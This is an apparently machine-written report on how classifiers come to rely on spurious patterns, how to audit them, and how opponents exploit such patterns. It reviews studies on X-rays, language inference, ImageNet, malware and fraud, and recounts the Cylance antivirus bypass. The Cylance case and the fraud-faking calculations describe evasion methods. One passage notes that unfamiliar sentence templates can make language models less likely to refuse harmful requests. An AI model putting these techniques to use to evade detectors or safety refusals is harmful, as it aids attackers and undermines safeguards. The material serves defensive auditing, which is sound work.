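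Holding out a site is impossible when each source supplies only one label, because removing a source removes its label too. Many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on data like this. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a similar dataset from 408 positive chest X-rays, taken from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. When tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, which were not part of this dataset, the model lost half of its predictive performance.

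They also trained models on the Valencia data, where the positive and negative films came from the same region, and again found high internal scores and low external ones. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap remained when they counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain it.

But an external test cannot reveal that a model relies on a pattern found in both the training and test hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues' networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as the ones they were trained on. If men made up more of the positive cases at both, a model could use sex to predict disease and still pass the test. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. Their tests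 make this plausible, but they do not measure how much each shared pattern contributed.

Owners can also test a dataset for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each respond to one type of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive films from its negative ones, the shortcut is available to any model trained on those films. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts for which there was no detective. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers tools that summarise a large collection of chest X-rays before training and suggest which films a person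 should review.

### Give the model too little information

If a model can do a task without the information the task requires, it must be getting the answers some other way. Researchers have tested for this most often in textual inference. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" contradicts "The man is asleep". Nobody should be able to label the pair from the hypothesis alone.

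Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the hypotheses of ten datasets without the premises. On six of the ten, it did significantly better than a baseline that always chose the most common label. On the Stanford dataset (SNLI), it labelled 69.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for the baseline and 89.3% for the best system with access to both sentences. On the SPR dataset, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result with premises was 80.6%.

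The explanation for SNLI probably lies in how people produced it. Crowdworkers read a picture caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and their choice of words gave the label away. Poliak and colleagues measured this for each word w and label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Here count(w, l) is how often the word occurs in hypotheses with that label. A value near 1 means the word nearly determines the label. They found many more sentences with such words in SNLI than in DPR, where reading the hypotheses did not help the model.

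This check takes few resources and is still used. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies it with a pre-trained language model in place of the older network. A bank could similarly train a fraud detector only on the formatting of its payment records. If the detector worked, the bank would know that formatting and fraud were linked in its data.

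A good score may not come from a dataset-specific pattern, because part of an input can carry legitimate information. For example, a hypothesis that describes something absurd is unlikely to follow from any premise, and a system that uses this fact is using knowledge about the world. A poor score doesn't rule out dataset-specific patterns either. The model may have been too weak to find them, as it may have been on the four datasets where it showed no gain. It would also miss any pattern that involves both sentences, such as the number of words they share.

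### Change the pattern and measure the output

The previous two checks show that a pattern is present and useful. To test whether a particular model relies on it, an auditor can change only the pattern in an input and compare the model's outputs.

DeGrave and colleagues tested how much a COVID-19 model relied on the markers that show left and right on an X-ray, which differed in style between the positive and negative films. They swapped the markers of one positive and one negative film and recorded the change in the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of COVID-19. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63 and the negative film's rose by 13.85, so the swap divided the model's odds of disease for the first patient by about 280 and multiplied them for the second by about a million.

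Any change to an image might disturb a model, so the researchers also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as exchanging the marker had, and only four raised the negative film's score more. Separately, they moved the shoulders in a negative film to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive films. This raised the log odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. Because these results come from individual films, they show that the model can respond strongly to a marker or a shoulder, but not that it does so on average.

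An auditor has to suspect a pattern before changing it. DeGrave and colleagues found candidate patterns in two ways. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, highlighted the markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The team also trained a pair of networks to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and the reverse. These networks altered the markers and borders, but also the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, so the classifier could use both kinds of evidence.

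Saliency maps can suggest what to test, but a plausible map does not prove that the model works as the map indicates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, advises researchers to evaluate the explanation method itself, using criteria such as accuracy and stability. For a particular pattern, researchers can check the map by changing that pattern in the input and seeing whether the model's output changes.

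### How few examples it takes

It would be convenient if models learned only the patterns that occurred often in their training data, since an auditor could then concentrate on those. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested this by adding an artificial pattern to a few training images from one class, such as the digit zero. They then added the same pattern to test images and calculated how often this raised the predicted probability of that class, f, by more than a threshold ε:

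f(image with pattern) − f(image) > ε

They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for the ten digits. With the strongest pattern, random noise spread over the whole picture, one to three altered images in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000 were enough for networks to learn to link the pattern to the class. Smaller patterns, such as a square in one corner, generally had less effect.

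Accuracy on unaltered test images was a poor indicator of whether a model relied on the added pattern. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the digit models, including some trained with thousands of altered images. It varied more for pictures of clothing, from 85.9% to 90.3%. When the team added the pattern to test images from the other classes, accuracy began to fall further once the training set contained somewhere between ten and a hundred altered examples.

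Artificial noise is an extreme case, so they also used photographs in which the background was the pattern. For instance, the only autumn scenes in a training set might be ten pictures of aeroplanes. In five of nine such trials, ten pictures were enough to make the network misclassify significantly more test images with that background. All of these experiments were on image classification, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in other tasks.

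Inspecting a random sample of training data is unlikely to reveal patterns this rare. If three of 50,000 images carry a pattern, an inspector who looks at 1,000 has about a 6% chance of seeing any of the three. A poisoning attack could plant such a pattern, but Yang and colleagues focused on patterns that get there by accident.

### Search for features that trigger a class

An auditor who doesn't suspect any particular pattern can search inside the model. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, for features that could make a classifier name an object that wasn't in the picture.

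They began with the classifier's last layer of internal features. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these features, and principal component analysis can regroup them into directions along which the training images of that class vary most. The score for image x then becomes

f_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + constant

where k is the class and α_l(x) is the contribution of the l-th direction. One direction for "hummingbird" might correspond to the bird's body and another to something that is often beside it. To see what a direction represented, the researchers altered a plain grey image until that contribution was as large as possible within a fixed budget of changes. The method needs a classifier trained to resist small adversarial alterations, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise instead of a recognisable object.

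For each class, a program picked the ten directions whose generated images most strongly triggered the class. A researcher then looked at each generated image next to the five training images with the largest contribution from that direction, and marked the direction as spurious if the images consistently showed an object other than the class itself. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

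Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings with real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Classifiers labeled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They chose "hummingbird" even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" was an available class. Only about 15% of the hummingbird training images clearly showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. Three ordinary classifiers made the same mistakes as the one used for the search, which suggests that their shared training data was the cause.

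The team then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features and used them to compare classifiers. They measured the AUC for separating genuine pictures of a class from pictures that show only the spurious feature, so a model that ignores the feature should score 1. The classifier used for the search scored 0.630. When the team removed the positive contributions of the marked directions, its score rose to 0.763 and its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. This is further evidence that the classifier had relied on those directions.

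Higher accuracy did not guarantee less reliance on these features. The model ConvNeXt-L classified more ordinary test images correctly than ViT-B (84.8% against 81.1%), but its score was lower (0.803 against 0.850), which indicates more reliance. When ViT-B was first trained on a larger dataset, in which some of the spurious objects are classes of their own, its score rose to 0.917. The scores exaggerate how often such errors would occur in practice, because the researchers kept only photographs that had already fooled at least two of four classifiers. One of the four was another version of ConvNeXt, which may have put ConvNeXt-L at a disadvantage.

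The search also depends on a person recognising what a feature represents. Someone can easily spot a bird feeder but would probably overlook a slight difference in staining between two hospitals. An earlier team examined internal features individually to search ImageNet and reported 630 spurious ones under looser criteria, but missed the bird feeder. Neither list should be taken as complete.

### Trace where the examples came from

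Some patterns are easier to find in the records of how people assembled a dataset than in the model. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, with two reviewers per paper. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of the papers, the data was to some degree unrepresentative of the real problem, and in 20% it clearly contained patterns unrelated to the security task. The 20% figure may be too low, because the reviewers often could not tell whether such patterns were present when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions.

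Their analysis of Android malware shows how such a pattern arises. Researchers often take apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources, and label an app as malicious if enough antivirus programs flag it. About 80% of all the apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten antivirus programs come from Chinese stores. A researcher who samples without regard to source will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google's store and malicious ones mostly from Chinese stores.

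To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones, either from Chinese stores or from Google's. They tested two published feature sets, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

| Features | Source of the malware | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese stores | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| DREBIN | Google's store | 84.6% | 98.0% |
| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 88.3% | 97.2% |
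| OPSEQS | Google's store | 73.4% | 94.8% |

With the DREBIN features, the classifier misses 154 of every thousand malicious apps instead of 36, but accuracy falls by only 1.4 percentage points because most of the apps are harmless. Malware that got into Google's store may also be inherently harder to recognise, so the store may not explain the whole drop. The web address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, which is more direct evidence that the classifier relies on where an app came from rather than what it does.

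Reading the examples also helps. Arp and colleagues read a random sample from a dataset of 39,757 pieces of code, about a quarter of which contained security flaws, and noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur with only one of the two labels. They found that a neural network built to detect these flaws was using such artefacts, and that a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. Comparing a complex model with a simple one is therefore another easy check. If the simple model does as well, the task in the dataset may be easier than the real one.

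This procedure's weakness is that it depends on good records. If nobody recorded which store an app came from, an auditor would have to infer the source from the apps themselves. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* still recommends the list of ten mistakes to anyone designing an experiment.

### Sentence structure in language models

Large language models learn from more text than anyone can read, and their developers often do not publish it, so audits often have to rely mainly on changing the input. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* to test whether models associate a question's grammatical structure with its subject area. They call a question's sequence of parts of speech its syntactic template. If geography questions often share the template of "Where is Paris located?", a model might give a geographical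 answer to anything with that template. One model did answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same template.

In their first experiment, they created the link deliberately by giving each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, its own template. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available language model, on 21,606 examples. They then asked about the same facts using either the familiar template or one from another subject area. In some tests they also replaced words with their opposites, so that the sentence no longer expressed the fact. The table gives the share of correct answers.

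| Size of OLMo-2 (parameters) | Original words, familiar template | Original words, other template | Opposite words, familiar template | Opposite words, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Reversing the meaning of the words made almost no difference when the template was familiar. Changing the template roughly halved the number of correct answers, and the drop was no smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Random words of the right grammatical type, however, reduced accuracy sharply, to 0.13 for the largest model, so structure alone was not enough.

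The second experiment tested existing models for the same dependence, using templates from a public set of training instructions. On a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative, with some words replaced by synonyms, an unfamiliar template lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.48 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, from 0.69 to 0.36 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 whether or not the template was familiar.

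This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's. Shaib and colleagues did not know which templates were in each model's training data, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails on a template's original wording is likely to fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason, so some of the gap would appear even if the model ignored structure. They also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these instructions. They tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. They also found that unfamiliar sentence structures can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests, which gives an opponent a reason to look for such links.

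### A sample audit table

An owner can record the results of an audit in a table with one line per pattern. The entries below come from the studies in this section. A working table should also list the patterns that the owner tested without finding an effect, so that nobody later confuses them with untested patterns. It need not rank the patterns by danger yet, since that depends on how hard it would be for an opponent to fake each one.

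| Pattern | How found | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the left or right marker on a chest X-ray | DeGrave and colleagues exchanged markers between two films and compared the effect with 1,000 random patches | Log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 on the positive film and rose by 13.85 on the negative one |
| Hospital that prepared a breast tumour slide | Howard and colleagues kept each hospital's slides out of either training or testing | AUC for predicting ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507 |
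| Wording of the hypothesis in SNLI | Poliak and colleagues withheld the premise | Model still labelled 69.0% of pairs correctly, against 34.3% for the commonest label |
| Bird feeder in a photograph | Neuhaus and colleagues searched the model's features, then collected photographs without hummingbirds | Four classifiers answered "hummingbird" |
| Web address of Google's app store | Arp and colleagues inspected the most influential features and changed the source of the malware | Detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6% with the new source; effect of the address alone not measured |
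| Sentence template tied to a subject area | Shaib and colleagues asked about the same facts with another area's template | Accuracy of the largest OLMo-2 fell from 0.94 to 0.40 |

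## Working out which patterns an opponent can exploit

An audit shows which patterns a model relies on, but an opponent will exploit only the ones worth faking. To rank them, the model's owner has to estimate what the opponent would gain from faking each pattern and how much money and effort it would take.

### The opponent's calculation

Studies have found that pupils from homes with more books do better at school. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that uses this fact to decide whom to admit. Books are cheap, so parents who know the rule can buy many before they apply and leave them unread. The number of books then becomes a poor predictor of how well the child will do.

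*Strategic Classification*, by Hardt and colleagues, treats the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which gives each case x a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees f and chooses the best response, which, as in the formula from Góis and colleagues, is the x′ that maximises the gain minus the manipulation cost, f(x′) − c(x, x′). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so someone the classifier would reject makes the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, but only if it costs less than 2. Someone the classifier already accepts changes nothing. Jury's score is the share of cases in which the decision after the change, f(x′), matches the correct label of the original x. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses this definition of the game, more than ten years later.

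The game assumes that Contestant knows the classifier exactly. Many organisations try to prevent this by keeping their models secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because details can leak and outsiders can often work out the classifier from its decisions.

In practice, the cost function is the hardest part to specify. It has to include any damage a change does to the opponent's own purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and gave the example of a message with a link to malware. The spammer could easily delete the link, but the message would then be useless to them, so the cost function should assign a high cost to deleting it. Even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and spammers did only a little gaming, the method classified more accurately than a standard classifier that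 ignored gaming. This result comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that rough cost estimates are still useful.

How hard it is for Jury to find a good classifier also depends on the form of the costs. In the school example, each number of books has its own price, and going from 50 books to 100 costs the difference, whatever the route. For costs like this, Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a classifier close to the best possible one. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. The owner of an existing model has an easier task, because finding an opponent's best response to one fixed classifier takes only arithmetic if the list of patterns is short.

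### Pricing the two clues in the fraud example

The earlier version of the fraud example assumed that faking the dataset mark was free and faking the stable sign was impossible. Suppose instead that a successful fraud is worth 20 to the fraudster, faking the mark costs 1 and faking the sign costs 50. A fraud that the detector flags brings in nothing. If both clues point to fraud, the fraudster has four options against the original detector:

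| Change | Decision | Fraudster's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flagged | 0 |
| Fake the mark | Passed | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| Fake the sign | Flagged | −50 |
| Fake both | Passed | 20 − 51 = −31 |

The best response is to fake the honest-looking mark on the 95% of frauds that lack it. The other 5% already carry the mark and get through unchanged, so the average gain per attempt is 0.95 × 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 19.05. Without faking, it would be 0.05 × 20 = 1. A model's exploitability is how much an opponent gains by playing the best response to it, which here is 19.05.

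The detector that uses only the stable sign flags 80% of frauds. Changing that sign to avoid being flagged would cost fraudsters 50 for a fraud worth 20, a loss of 30, so they don't change it. They gain 0.2 × 20 = 4 per attempt on average, the same as they would if they didn't know about the detector.

The detector that the bank retrained on attacked payments has an exploitability of 19.96, slightly worse than the original's. It treats the fraudulent-looking mark as a sign of honesty, and because 95% of frauds carry that mark naturally, most fraudsters no longer need to fake anything.

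These results depend on how much a fraud is worth. If it is worth 60, faking the sign brings a profit of 10, and the average gain against the sign-only detector rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. A sign that protects small payments may therefore fail on large ones, so the owner should compare the cost of faking a pattern with the value of the largest possible fraud as well as the typical one.

### What the opponent knows and can change

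The calculation assumed that fraudsters understood the detector and could alter either clue. Real opponents usually know less. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. Their questions for each dimension can be applied to the bank:

| Dimension | What to ask | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
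| Features | Which features does the attacker know about, and can they see the exact values? | A fraudster may know that the bank reads the form but not that it records the quirk |
| Algorithm | Does the attacker know the type of model, the training method or the parameters? | Without them, the fraudster has to practise on a substitute |
| Instances | Which training examples does the attacker have, and are they enough to train a good model? | Anyone with the old payment records could discover that the mark predicted fraud |
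| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects? | The mark for 1, the sign for 50 |

Features, algorithm and instances describe what the attacker knows, and leverage describes what they can do. Suciu and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to change a feature indirectly even if it is secret. For example, a fraudster who copies a genuine customer's entire form will reproduce the honest-looking mark without knowing it exists. Hiding the list of features therefore doesn't necessarily protect them.

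Limited leverage can protect a model, because features the attacker can't change may outweigh the ones they can. In the fraud example, a single stable sign is too weak for this, since its likelihood ratio is only 4 and the mark's is 19. But suppose the detector had three independent signs of the same strength and a fraudster could fake none of them. When all three pointed to fraud, the combined ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4 / 19, or about 3.4, and the detector would flag the payment despite the fake mark. This would happen in 0.8³, or 51%, of frauds, so the bank would catch about half of them without removing the mark from the model.

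An opponent's knowledge also affects which patterns it can exploit. When Suciu and colleagues limited the attacker along these dimensions, an existing evasion attack worked less well than earlier tests had suggested.

### Patterns that hold everywhere and are cheap to fake

Testing a model at other sites shows whether its patterns hold there, but not how hard they would be to fake. The table gives an example of each combination of these two properties.

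| | Cheap to fake | Expensive to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Holds at other sites | Number of books at home | Delivery to an address with no link to the cardholder |
| Holds only in the training data | Quirk in how software filled in a payment form | Staining and scanning style of one hospital's tumour slides |

How hard a pattern is to change depends on who the opponent is. A patient who wanted a different diagnosis could hardly change how a hospital stains its slides, but the hospital's own laboratory could.

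The quirk in the form and the staining style would both fail at a new site, so an external test has a good chance of exposing them. Of the two, only the quirk is likely to attract an opponent. An external test is less likely to expose the number of books, which could predict school results in every town where researchers tested it until a school announced that the number counted. Collecting data from more places would make the owner more confident in this pattern without making it any safer. The delivery address is the only pattern in the table that an owner could rely on both at new sites and against an opponent, but only for prizes worth less than the cost of faking an address.

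### Image features too small to see

The books are an imagined case, but there is experimental evidence that ordinary image classifiers depend on patterns that predict well and are easy to fake. It comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

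E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change δ from some permitted set:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training uses both features that an attacker can reverse and features that an attacker can't. Suppose the attacker can shift the value of any feature by 0.3. A feature that averages 1 in the direction of the correct label still averages 0.7 after the attack, but one that averages 0.1 now averages −0.2, which points toward the wrong label.

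To find out whether fragile features are useful on their own, the researchers built a training set in which the labels looked wrong. For each picture, they chose a different target class, altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture that still looked like a dog to any person might carry the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

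They picked the target class in two ways. The first was at random, so the visible content was almost no help in predicting the label. The second was by a fixed rule (every dog picture was assigned the class "cat", for instance), so a classifier that learned from the visible content would give wrong answers in the test. The table shows accuracy on normal test pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

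| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier beat the 10% that guessing would score on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helped it classify unaltered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that attackers succeed partly by manipulating features that are useful for classification.

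The same features help explain why an attack on one model often works on another. The team trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule pictures. The better a kind of network learned from these pictures, the more often attacks made for the original classifier also fooled ordinary networks of that kind. In terms of the FAIL model, an attacker may need to know little about the target's algorithm if different algorithms find the same fragile features.

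In one of several published objections, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had carried traces of ordinary, robust features into the pictures with random targets. A simple linear model that could use only robust features scored 23.5% after training on that set, so some of the original result did come from such traces. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but the published CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, which would make the traces' share of the result larger. On the fixed-rule set, the same kind of model scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is more reliable than the random-target one.

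*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attack can also exploit quirks of a single trained network. Nakkiran altered pictures to fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. Under one common limit on the size of the changes, these pictures fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attack pictures on a new network. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his pictures, the resulting classifier scored only 2.5% on normal ones, so the altered pictures contained almost nothing useful to learn.

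Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing a network's quirks would leave the useful but fragile features in place. An owner who retrains a model from a new random start would probably remove a weakness of the kind Nakkiran built, but the new model will learn a useful pattern again because it is in the data.

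In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often each kind of weakness occurs. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They then attacked a network and checked whether each successful attack also changed the output of four other networks trained in the same way. If an attack shifted their output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, they counted it as very likely exploiting a quirk of the attacked network. About 40% of successful attacks met this test when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Attackers who could make larger changes therefore mostly manipulated patterns that the networks shared. The method assumes that similar networks learn similar patterns, and they say that this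 may not be true for every architecture or dataset.

It is less clear that these fragile features hold "everywhere". The CIFAR-10 test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so the experiments show that the features generalise to new pictures, but not whether they generalise to new sources. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that contained mainly fragile features, using methods that learn from images without labels. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, the worst method reached only 31% of the accuracy it achieved with normal pictures, compared with 79% for robust features. They call the fragile features shortcuts that belong to one way of training. But most deployed classifiers are trained with labels, so this finding gives their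 owners little reassurance.

### The antivirus program and the video game

Cylance PROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, announced that they could make PROTECT accept almost any malicious file. They describe their work in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). One of them told SearchSecurity that the analysis and writing together took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

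The product converted each file into about 7,000 features and combined them into a score between −1,000 (most malicious) and +1,000 (most harmless). Some features described how the program was built and would have been difficult to change without breaking it. Many others depended on pieces of text inside the file, which need not have anything to do with what the program does.

The researchers found that the model was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular video game. One hacking tool scored −852, but after they gave it some of the game's superficial characteristics, it scored +999 and still worked as before.

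The researchers could only guess how the bias arose. The product had a second mechanism, which compared files with a short list of approved and blocked program families and could override the main score, and the game was on this list. They suggested that the model had once given false alarms on the game, that Cylance had added it to the list as a quick fix, and that the company had later retrained the main model to classify the game correctly. If so, the retraining trained the model to treat text from the game as evidence that a file was harmless.

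This evidence was accurate when the model learned it. Like the number of books, the pattern holds at other sites but is easy to fake. Real copies of the game are harmless on every computer, so a test on new customers' files would have confirmed the pattern. The list of approved families was harder to exploit, even though it had probably caused the problem. To match an entry, a file had to be close to it on thousands of features at once, and the researchers stopped trying because some of those features were too difficult to change.

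The FAIL dimensions explain why two people needed only a week. The product ran on customers' machines, so anyone with a copy could study its features and its model. The researchers had none of Cylance's training files, but the list of approved families gave them a good idea of what to look for. They had leverage over only some of the 7,000 features, but those were enough.

How well the bypass worked depends on who was counting:

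| Source | Files tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Ten most common malware samples of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files from online collections | 88.54% |
| CERT note | Reported figure for malicious files tested | About 85% |
| Cylance | Internal testing | 50% |

CERT's 85% figure comes from the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about a software flaw. CERT was passing on a reported rate, so its figure is not an independent check on the researchers' result. Cylance didn't explain how it arrived at 50%, and the samples may have been quite different. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because an attacker can try one file after another with very little effort. CERT also wrote that the effort needed would be low at either rate.

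Cylance released an update on 21 July, three days after the announcement. The company disputed the word "universal" and described the problem as the manipulation of one type of feature in limited circumstances. It said it had added controls to detect tampering with the features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

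Removing those features makes manipulation harder, which is the defence implied by the best-response model. CERT expected the update to stop the published attack and make similar ones more difficult, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT inferred this from other fields, such as face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of program files limits attackers more. On 7 September, the researchers reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. They had not been able to check the company's claim that it had fixed the business edition.

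### Do published attacks exaggerate the danger?

The researchers' report, the CERT note and the SearchSecurity article don't mention any criminal use of the Cylance bypass. This gap is common in the evidence on adversarial attacks, because researchers carry out most of the well-documented ones. Suciu and colleagues warn that tests which overestimate an attacker's abilities misrepresent the threat. Many published attacks assume complete knowledge of the model, but most security products are proprietary.

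Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most real applications have no immediate need for models designed to resist attack. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary cases, and training them can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Changing the system around the model may be cheaper.

Their argument rests on a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the owner would give up by switching to a robust model. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that attacks fool the robust model no more often than other cases do. If r is the cost of an error on an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error, solving their equation for the largest acceptable loss gives

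z = A·p·r / (1 − p + p·r)

When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, r is 1 and z is A·p. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, so the robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. That allows a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points, before counting the cost of training.

The answer depends heavily on r. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same formula allows a loss of 8.7 points, and at a hundred times it allows almost 48. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be very large. A borrower who was approved by mistake may repay voluntarily or under legal pressure, but a fraudster may already have moved the money out of the lender's reach. They also name fraud, malware and intrusion detection as the areas where attacks are most relevant. Their conclusion is therefore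 strongest for models that nobody outside the company can influence or profit from, and much weaker for a bank's fraud detector.

The formula also treats p as a fixed number, which an owner would presumably estimate from past cases. In the fraud example, learning about the mark raises the average gain per attempt from 1 to 19.05, which would attract more fraudsters. The rate of attacks is therefore also a pattern that can change once people know how the model works.

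Published attacks can also be unrealistic in how they measure the attacker's difficulties. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, explains that researchers usually judge how much a change hinders the attacker by its mathematical size, mainly out of convention. Size is a poor measure of this. A malware author can easily add a large amount of irrelevant material to a file, while a very small change to the code may stop it from working. A model could therefore resist every small change and still be easy to fool, or fail in the laboratory and still be safe in practice if the changes needed to fool it would ruin the attack.

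The realism objection is a good reason to reject generic threat models, but it doesn't justify ignoring opponents when the prize is large and faking is easy. The Cylance case is also evidence against relying on secrecy. The model was proprietary and its developers had encrypted it, yet two people who said they were not AI experts defeated it in a week.

### The cost of searching

So far, the prices have covered only the faking of a pattern the opponent already knows. Finding the pattern costs something too, but the opponent pays for this only once. If the search costs S, each use brings an extra gain of g, and the opponent expects n uses before the owner closes the gap, the search is worthwhile when

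n·g > S

In the fraud example, g is 19.05 − 1 = 18.05. If finding the mark took 10,000 worth of work, a fraudster would need 555 attempts to recover that cost, and many would not bother. If the search cost 100, six attempts would be enough.

Opponents can also share what they find. CERT warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the Cylance bypass on any program they had, because someone else had already done the difficult part. The model's owner should therefore count how all likely opponents could use a discovery, even if no single opponent could justify searching for it.

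Automated tools could make S much smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI systems carry out hacking tasks, and progress on those tasks is indirect evidence about S. Much of the work on Cylance was ordinary hacking, taking a piece of software apart, so an AI system that was good at this could probably have saved the researchers time. But finding a flaw in software is a different task from finding a pattern that a classifier relies on, so a score on hacking tasks can't be converted into a value for S. To find S, a model's owner has to measure how much time and money it takes to find an exploitable pattern in that model.

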